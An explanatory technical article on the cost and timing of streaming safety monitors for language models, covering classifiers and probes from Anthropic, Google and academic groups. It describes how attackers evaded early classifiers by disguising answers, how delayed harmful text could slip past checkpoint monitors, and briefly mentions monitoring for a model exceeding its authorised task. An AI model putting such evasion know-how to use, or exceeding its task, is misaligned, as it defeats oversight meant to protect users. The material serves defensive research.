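A probe that reads every layer uses 188,416 numbers per token in this example. Each layer can calculate its own share of the probe's total and pass on a single number, so the software does not have to gather all 188,416 in one place.

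### Anthropic's first classifiers

The best-documented production history comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the company's first system. It used two classifiers, trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as it was generated. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

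The design had to show users the first words quickly and the rest as the model generated it. The output classifier reused its earlier calculations, so checking each new token took only one more step. Even so, the system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers.

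Checking every token does not by itself keep harmful text from the user. The software also has to hold back each piece of text until the output classifier has checked it, or stop the output quickly enough that little gets through. When outside testers attacked an early version, a software fault let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that reduced computation by reusing the main model's hidden states. The best one added about as much computation as one more layer and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 per cent. Anthropic cautioned that nobody had yet tested these classifiers against attackers who adapted to them.

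### A cheap screen before an expensive one

Attackers got past the first system by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. Testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the system it replaced.

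To reduce this cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The first stage read all traffic and passed about 10 per cent of it to the second, which cost about three times as much to run. If the first stage costs one unit, the total is

1 × 100% + 3 × 10% = 1.3 units

Running the larger classifier on everything would take 3 units of compute, so the two-stage arrangement, which takes 1.3, saves more than half. The smaller classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that 1.3 because it reads everything, so making the larger one more efficient would hardly help.

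In the January 2026 system, a linear probe therefore replaced the smaller classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, so the total fell to about 3 × 5.5% = 0.165 units. This is about an eighth of 1.3, consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
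|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100.0 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final system uses about one forty-third of the exchange classifier's computation. Part of that saving comes from moving the larger classifier to a newer, more efficient model, which cut its computation to a third regardless of how often the system checks. The last refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service.

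Testers found one weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, they would have found about 1.7, so the final system's lower rate could easily be due to chance. The tests do suggest that the final system, which uses less compute, is about as hard to defeat as the earlier ones. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

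Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system would add roughly 1 per cent to computation if applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0. The figures in the table give a similar result, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second-stage classifier needs the same amount of computation whatever model it protects.

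### Training a probe on whole answers

A probe that runs during an answer has to classify text before the answer is finished. The labels in Anthropic's training data covered whole exchanges and did not mark where harm began. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's estimate towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this.

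First, they averaged the probe's score over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Here z_t is the score at token t, and a score above zero means that harm is more likely than not. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5, so one odd token does not raise an alarm. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins, the average first rises above zero at the ninth harmful token. In live use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

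Second, they gave each position a weight that grows with its score:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄_s / τ) over all positions s)

loss = sum of w_t × (penalty at position t)

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A small τ concentrates the loss on the positions that look most harmful, while a large τ spreads it evenly. The researchers set τ to 1. The next table shows the effect on two invented 100-token answers.

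| Answer | Averaged scores | Loss, equal weights | Loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −4 for 80 tokens, then 4 for 20 | 3.22 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | −4 for 90 tokens, 4 for 10 | 0.42 | 4.01 |

Equal weights heavily penalise the probe on the first answer, even though it correctly classifies the opening as harmless and then detects the harm. They penalise it only lightly on the second, where it raises a false alarm. The new weights reverse both results, which suits a monitor that can stop an answer, because a single false alarm deprives the user of the rest of the answer.

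On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, averaging and weighting both reduced the attack success rate, and using them together reduced it most. Reading all layers brought the rate down to about 1.4 per cent, and reading fewer raised it. The probe did nearly as well as the larger separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm anywhere in the answer, so some harmful text may have appeared before the alarm.

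The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. For traffic that the probe escalates, the production system averages their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. On the recorded exchanges, such a combination was more robust than running the classifier on everything and used about a hundredth of the compute. The saving in production was smaller, at most a factor of about 18, because the probe escalates 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier.

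### How long the user waits

*AERIC* (2026) measured how long people wait for an answer, which operation counts do not show. It tested a small probe-like monitor, also called AERIC, and three separate classifiers. The AERIC monitor reads one layer of the main model and estimates whether harm is about to begin. The main model, Qwen3-8B, answered 63 harmful prompts in at most 64 tokens each. Without a monitor, an answer took about 1.2 seconds.

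| Monitor | How often it ran | Mean time per answer (ms) | Added delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC | Every token | 1,191 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | Every token | 2,088 | 79.40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Every 8 tokens | 3,026 | 158.73 |
| WildGuard | Every 8 tokens | 3,685 | 216.74 |

ShieldGemma and WildGuard were the slowest even though they ran an eighth as often. Both were built to judge complete text, so the researchers had to rerun them as the answer grew, and ShieldGemma had to check it against four separate policies. Qwen3Guard-Stream is built to follow an answer as it grows. How well a monitor reuses its earlier work can therefore matter more for speed than how often it runs.

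The measured delays were also longer than the number of added operations would predict. A four-billion-parameter classifier should add about 50 per cent to the operations of an eight-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3Guard-Stream added 79 per cent to the time. AERIC stores about 1.6 million numbers, so it should need at most about 3 million operations per token, or 0.02 per cent of the main model's work, but it added 2.34 per cent to the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the software that extracts and processes the hidden states.

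All the measurements come from one graphics card and include the time for both the answer and the monitoring. A company could run a separate classifier on other hardware while the main model continues, which would shorten the wait without reducing the computation. Answers always continued after an alarm, so the figures leave out any time that stopping early would save.

### Hiding the delay between sentences

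In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter classifier to check an answer at the end of each sentence or similar short chunk. The software holds each chunk in a buffer until the classifier approves it, and the main model writes the next chunk in the meantime.

The average answer in their data had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 milliseconds. If the main model paused for every check, the answer would take 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. If it instead keeps writing during the checks at 160 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. Only the last check then delays the answer, by 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the checks take slightly longer than the writing, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

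These are estimates from replayed answers, not measurements of a working service. They assume that each check takes a fixed time, but two models that share a processor may slow each other down. They also measure only when the answer ends, not how long the user waits for it to begin. At 40 tokens per second, the first 10-token chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so the user sees nothing for 286 milliseconds. Without the buffer, the first token would appear after about 25 milliseconds. A probe can avoid most of this wait because its score is ready almost as soon as the token is.

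Stopping a harmful answer early saves the computation of generating the rest. The following figures are averages for unsafe answers in five test datasets, including the researchers' own StreamSafe.

| Test data | Share of answer read before alarm (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7 | 64 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7 | 90 |
| XSTest | 7.2 | 253 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7 | 451 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0 | 164 |

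Stopping a harmful answer early saves many tokens, but in ordinary use the savings would not offset the computation the monitor uses. If one answer in a thousand were harmful and stopping it saved 451 tokens, the average saving would be less than half a token per answer, and the monitor would still have to read the other 999 answers in full.

### Monitoring at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using Flash only when the probe gave an uncertain result led to fewer weighted errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth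 of the cost. These error rates are highly uncertain, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

The tests covered only prompts, not generated answers, but they show that a probe that usually needs few computing resources can need many more when prompts are long. Some prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's states for a million tokens fill about 8 gigabytes. Training on such long prompts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, mainly because the data did not fit in the processors' memory.

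A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in long prompts, because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, which diluted the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues instead took the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens, with learned weights for each token. This probe was also trained only on short prompts, but it missed 3 per cent of the attacks in long ones. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

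OpenAI reports much higher compute use for a different kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitor looks for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as exceeding its authorised task, as well as harmful text. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a figure from OpenAI of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". An OpenAI spokesperson linked that figure to internal research, so it may not apply to customers' use of the model. Anthropic's 1 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent are for different kinds of monitoring, so the gap does not show that one company monitors more efficiently.

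### Costs outside the percentages

Anthropic's system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Adding a probe for another subject would take almost no compute, but a larger classifier would have to process the traffic it escalated. Ten probes that each escalated a different 5.5 per cent would send more than half of all traffic to that classifier. Attackers or a specialised group of users could also trigger far more escalations than ordinary traffic does.

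Developers have to repeat some of the work for each new model, because a probe depends on how that model represents harm. A new version may need new training data, thresholds and tests. Any-Depth Alignment's probe, for example, raised many more false alarms on newer models. The published percentages also leave out the labour of finding weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their early system and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across their test questions.

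The low cost of probes mainly benefits those who run the model themselves. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually receives only text, so it cannot use a probe. It has to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the provider's monitoring.

Whoever runs an open-weight model also decides whether to monitor it. A developer can publish a probe that takes almost no extra compute, but a user who wants harmful answers can leave it out. Safety training, such as Qi and colleagues' training on recovery examples, changes the weights, so users get its effects with the model, though further training can weaken them.

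## How early a monitor can recognise a harmful response

A developer who runs the model saves almost nothing by switching a probe off after the start of the response, but a company that pays for a separate classifier could save much more by giving it only the prompt and the response's first sentence. Whether the classifier can safely skip the rest depends on how soon a harmful response becomes recognisable.

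Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe two timing errors. A monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen some of the harmful content. Reducing one error tends to increase the other because, as *FreoStream* (2026) points out, a streaming monitor cannot read tokens that the model has not yet written. For example, an answer that begins by naming the first thing needed to make a compound could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A monitor that stops every such answer at that point will interrupt legitimate ones, but one that waits for certainty may let part of a procedure reach the user.

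### What the prompt reveals

The earliest a monitor can act is before the response begins. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how well a prompt's harmfulness label predicts whether the response will be harmful. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled a response harmful if it complied with a malicious request, which produced 41,944 labelled prompt-response pairs.

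About 53 per cent of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7 per cent of the responses were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46 per cent of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Most of the disagreements were malicious prompts that received safe answers. Whether a response was harmful also depended on the model. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but exactly one did so for 159 of these and all seven for only 18. A prompt label is the same for every model, so it cannot capture these differences.

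The labels account for part of the disagreement. In two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" meant a prompt injection, which is an attempt to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything harmful. Those two collections supplied about 84 per cent of the malicious prompts. A label applied only to prompts that ask for something harmful might predict outcomes better.

Classifiers that had learned from actual outcomes were better at predicting harm from the prompt. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five on complete exchanges, then tested them with and without the response. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches harmful cases without flagging safe ones. Random guessing would score about 0.04. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the response. The fifth, Llama Guard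 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.89. When the four used only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. Classifiers trained specifically for prompts might do better, but these results suggest that the response contains much information that the prompt lacks.

### How much of the answer is enough

Mishra and colleagues showed the classifiers a growing share of each response. With only the first 30 per cent, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 per cent of their full-response score. For four of the five, most of the gain came from the first 10 per cent.

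A monitor in use could not apply this result directly, because an answer's length is unknown until it ends. In a 1,000-token answer, 30 per cent is 300 tokens, and some of them may already be harmful. The score also measures how well a classifier separates harmful responses from safe ones, not how much harmful text the user has seen by then.

Mishra and colleagues propose a system that would check the answer at a few fixed points. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about these checkpoints could open with harmless text or delay the harmful part until a checkpoint had passed. They did not run the complete stop-or-continue system, so their results do not show how many safe answers it would stop, how many harmful ones it would miss or how much harmful text it would let through. A probe that checks every token leaves no gaps to exploit, but an attacker may still find text that it misclassifies.

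### Where harm begins

If harmful responses were nearly always harmful from the start, a monitor could safely stop early. Two projects seem to disagree almost completely on whether they are. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Kelp* that the first harmful word appeared within the first ten tokens in only 1.25 per cent of samples. Lenin and colleagues write that nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token. In their main training set, this was true of 141,599 of 144,721 harmful responses, or 97.8 per cent.

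| | Kelp | HaloGuard 2.0, main training set |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | Instruction-tuned chat models | Several models, some with weakened safety training |
| What counts as the onset | The first harmful word | The start of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe |
| How it was located | A language model, Kimi-K2, picked out the word | A language model quoted the passage |
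| Result | 1.25% within the first ten positions | 97.8% at the first token |

The definitions can give different answers for the same text. Suppose a response begins, "Sure, here is a short message that you could send to frighten your neighbour". The first harmful word is arguably "frighten", the twelfth. A judge looking for the passage that makes the response unsafe might instead quote the whole sentence, which would put the start of the harm at the first token rather than outside the first ten.

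A difference in wording like this can move the onset by a sentence or so, but it cannot explain a long harmless introduction. One of the responses that Li and colleagues reproduce opens with a disclaimer about ethics and only gradually becomes specific. Chat models with safety training may often hedge in this way before they comply. Lenin and colleagues say that the compliant models that generated their harmful responses tend to start answering immediately. The choice of models therefore probably explains much of the gap, but neither group applied its definition to the other's responses, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

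Both figures also depend on a language model's judgement of where harm appears in a response. Li and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 matched human labels 97 per cent of the time, but those labels were for whole responses, not positions within them. Human annotators can disagree even about whole responses. In Mishra and colleagues' study, two annotators labelled the same 1,050 responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

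Neither figure holds for all models. Kelp's is probably the better guide to ordinary chat models, and HaloGuard's to models without effective safety training. A monitor may recognise a harmful response early even if the harmful content starts late. If a model answers a plainly harmful request with "Sure, here is", the monitor has strong evidence before the first harmful word.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

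If harm nearly always begins immediately in the harmful responses of a training set, a monitor can learn to judge the prompt instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues label tokens safe before the harm begins and unsafe from then on. When harm begins at the first token, every token in the response has the same label, so a monitor can get them all right by predicting that label at the start, when it has processed little except the prompt. The prediction is often right because harmful answers mostly follow harmful prompts, and an ordinary test does not reveal how the monitor made it.

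Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard trained on the main set stopped the harmful response and allowed the safe one in 13.9 per cent of pairs. It stopped both in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent. Its first alarm on the harmful responses typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. A guard that ignored the responses would have treated both the same way in every pair, so this guard made some use of them, but most of its verdicts depended on the prompt.

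To correct this, the researchers trained a copy of the guard on another 106,043 responses, about half of them safe. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length, so the guard cannot use the prompt to tell them apart. About half of the unsafe responses begin with harmless text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A model generated the harmless and harmful parts separately, so the exact position where the harm begins is known. Training gave tokens within 16 positions of that point three times the usual weight.

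Less careful versions of this data did not work. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe twins, false alarms halved, but the share of harmful responses the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to classify whole topics as safe. In another attempt, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9 to 88 per cent, but performance on six standard tests hardly changed. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's style.

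The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy. Its F1 score on the six tests is 83.6 out of 100, up from 72.8, and it raises 38 per cent fewer false alarms. F1 combines the accuracy of the guard's alarms with the share of harmful responses it catches. The gain may be smaller on new data, because the researchers based some of the corrective examples on the guard's errors in these tests, though they did not train it on the test items themselves.

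Averaging also made the guard worse at noticing harm that begins partway through. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone scored 72.6 per cent on what the researchers call onset recall, while the averaged guard scored 47.6 per cent. The averaged guard had the better F1, 81.0 against 76.3, so a developer who chose by F1 would have picked the guard with lower onset recall.

### Alarms before the harm

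In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared when three monitors first raised an alarm with when human annotators judged that a response became unsafe. Annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and the researchers took the first marked token as the onset. They recorded the position of each monitor's first alarm as a fraction of the response's length.

Two of the monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, had learned from labels on individual tokens. Both raised many more alarms near the beginning of the response than the human-marked onsets would justify. The third, NExT-Guard, followed the distribution of onsets closely. It uses no token labels. Instead, it takes a classifier built to judge complete text and looks inside it with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it calculates

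score = (average on unsafe examples − average on safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature that averages 3 on unsafe examples and 1 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each, scores 2. The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32, and adds up their activity at each token, weighted by these scores. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

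Fang and colleagues regard the early alarms as premature and attribute them to isolated keywords. They may be right, but the comparison cannot show it. An alarm raised before a response turns harmful prevents the harm, and it is an error only if the monitor would also have stopped a similar response that stayed safe. Researchers can check this with matched pairs like those in HaloGuard's test, but not with harmful responses alone.

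The match between the distributions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a monitor could flag some responses too early and others too late and still produce a similar distribution overall. The researchers chose responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate, so gradual or ambiguous harm is probably rare among them.

### Learning the onset from whole-response labels

Labelling individual tokens is expensive, and most public datasets label only complete responses. Copying a harmful response's label to every token marks its harmless opening as unsafe. The weights in Anthropic's probe training were meant to avoid this problem.

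Kelp, a small module that reads the protected model's hidden states and keeps a running memory of risk, replaces the missing labels with a fixed assumption. Training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the response's label. In between, it discourages the risk score from falling or changing often. On one test, a version without these rules had an F1 of 84 when only its final verdict counted, but 51 when an alarm at any token counted. With the rules, the any-token F1 rose to 83.

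Li and colleagues also compared Kelp with SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its words and, by their account, affects only the first one or two tokens. Without a safeguard, 16.5 per cent of responses were harmful. SafeDecoding reduced this to 14.4 per cent, while replacing every response that Kelp flagged with a refusal reduced it to 2.0 per cent. This result favours monitoring the whole response, but the two methods differ in much more than timing, and a stronger intervention at the start might have done better.

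Kelp's assumption suits the responses that Li and colleagues measured, but it would be wrong for almost every harmful response in HaloGuard's main training set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, avoid assuming a position by letting the monitor estimate the onset from its own earlier scores. Their method has four steps:

1. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1.
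2. After each pass, the method finds where the monitor's risk score rose and calculates each rise as a share of the total.
3. It adds up these shares from left to right, which gives a running total c that climbs from 0 to 1.
4. The target for the next pass is β + (1 − β)·c, where β falls from 1 to 0 over the course of training.

The next table works through an invented five-token response.

| Token | Earlier risk score | Share of total rise | Running total c | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0 |
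|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a test of 467 safe and 533 harmful responses, copying the label to every token led the monitor to stop 137 safe responses (29 per cent) and miss 10 harmful ones (2 per cent). With the refined targets, it stopped 38 safe responses (8 per cent) and missed 31 harmful ones (6 per cent).

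The method can sharpen only a change that the monitor's scores already show. If a monitor judged the prompt and gave a high score from the first token, its scores would contain little information about where harm began. Wei and colleagues had no labels for where harm truly began, so they could not check the estimated positions. They also note that their main measure, which counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful response as a success, does not show how early the alarm came. In one of their examples, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The measure counts this case as a complete success, although the monitor stopped the answer at token 105, after the user had received four suggestions.

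### How false alarms add up

Each check is another chance to stop a safe answer. If a monitor has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm at each token, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-token answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5 per cent

This is the formula used earlier for answers that turn harmful. At 5,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is 39 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent over 1,000 tokens, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 tokens. This seems a strong argument for reading only the opening.

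Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, however, because the monitor computes them from almost the same text, and averaging over recent tokens strengthens the correlation. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) describes the same effect in other kinds of monitoring, where overlapping windows of data make successive test results strongly correlated. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, so the same number of flagged tokens affects fewer answers than it would if the scores were independent.

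In every row of the next table, the monitor wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the tokens in safe 1,000-token answers. The rows differ only in how these false flags cluster. The last column shows a monitor that acts only when it flags two tokens in a row.

| How the flagged tokens fall | Answers stopped, one flag enough | Answers stopped, two in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.5% | 0.001% |
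| In runs averaging 20 tokens | 0.5% | 0.47% |
| Every token of an answer or none | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A per-token false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how many users will lose a safe answer. The table also shows that smoothing removes isolated spikes very effectively but does little when a monitor misclassifies a whole passage. This applies both to requiring consecutive flags and to averaging scores, as Anthropic's probe does.

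Smoothing can also hide very short harmful answers, so Lenin and colleagues use two rules in HaloGuard. It stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The version for 17 languages requires three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

A more general solution is to set the threshold using complete answers. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count any alarm during a safe response as a false alarm, and choose a threshold that limits how often this happens. In the compact version given by *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), the developer runs the monitor on n safe examples, records the highest score in each and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the maximum in position (n + 1)(1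 − α), rounded up. With 999 safe answers and a limit of 1 per cent, it is the 990th.

Each answer contributes only one number, so correlation between its tokens does not matter. The limit also holds throughout the answer because the highest score so far can only rise, as *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) explains for the detection of AI-generated video. If few safe examples have crossed the threshold by the end, no more than that can have crossed it at any earlier point.

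The guarantee assumes that future answers resemble the calibration examples. A service that calibrated on short answers and later produced long ones could exceed its limit on false alarms. Even when the limit holds on average, long answers will probably trigger more false alarms than short ones.

Calibration also does not improve a poor monitor. Schirmer and colleagues controlled false alarms on two collections of harmful exchanges. They caught nearly all the harmful responses in one, using a monitor trained to recognise harm token by token, but fewer than 80 per cent in the other, using Llama Guard.

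### Testing for timing

A test that gives one verdict per response can make monitors with very different timing look the same. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* using answers that fall into endless repetition, a failure whose onset is easier to locate than that of harm. They set each monitor's threshold by the share of healthy answers it was allowed to flag wrongly, then measured when its alarms came relative to the onset of repetition.

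Probes at every layer of one model scored above 0.96 on the usual measure, the chance that a repetitive answer scores higher than a healthy one. But the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition began as the worst layer did. A rule that looked only at length also scored almost perfectly, although it could not raise an alarm until the answer reached its maximum length. In two of the three models, the selected probes typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, while in the third they typically raised it afterwards.

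De Negri and colleagues also compared the probes with alarms raised at random positions. When a failure begins late, even a random alarm will often come before it, so a high share of early alarms counts in the probes' favour only if it exceeds chance. The same comparison would be useful for harmful content, but the probes' results may not apply there because repetition and harm are very different failures.

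Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard detected 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of safe ones. Without also knowing where the harm began, a reader cannot tell whether SentGuard recognised it promptly, predicted it or reacted to the prompt. The false-alarm rate matters at least as much. If one response in a thousand were harmful, 100,000 responses would produce about 90 correct alarms and 7,400 false ones. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because these tests contain many safe responses on sensitive subjects, but a public service would need a rate far below 7.41 per cent.

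With some datasets, researchers can measure only roughly how early or late an alarm comes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses 813 unsafe responses labelled with the sentence where harm begins, but not the exact token. These labels are precise enough to show that an alarm came several sentences late, but not whether it came five tokens early.

A monitor's measured success depends most on how many of the harmful test responses begin harmlessly. A monitor that detects harm at the first token but misses any that begins later would catch 97.8 per cent of the harmful responses in HaloGuard's main training set. It would catch only 48.8 per cent in the corrective set, where the other 51.2 per cent turn harmful later. A test that rarely includes late harm therefore cannot show whether a monitor can safely stop reading after the opening.

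Tests of late harm should include responses that refuse and then comply, and responses with long harmless introductions. Lenin and colleagues report that both had defeated an earlier version of their guard. They added refuse-then-comply examples to the training data. For long responses, the current guard reads one stretch from the start and another from the end, together about twice the 2,048 tokens it can handle at once. It would skip part of the middle of any longer response, and a test that placed harm only near the beginning or the end would not detect this.
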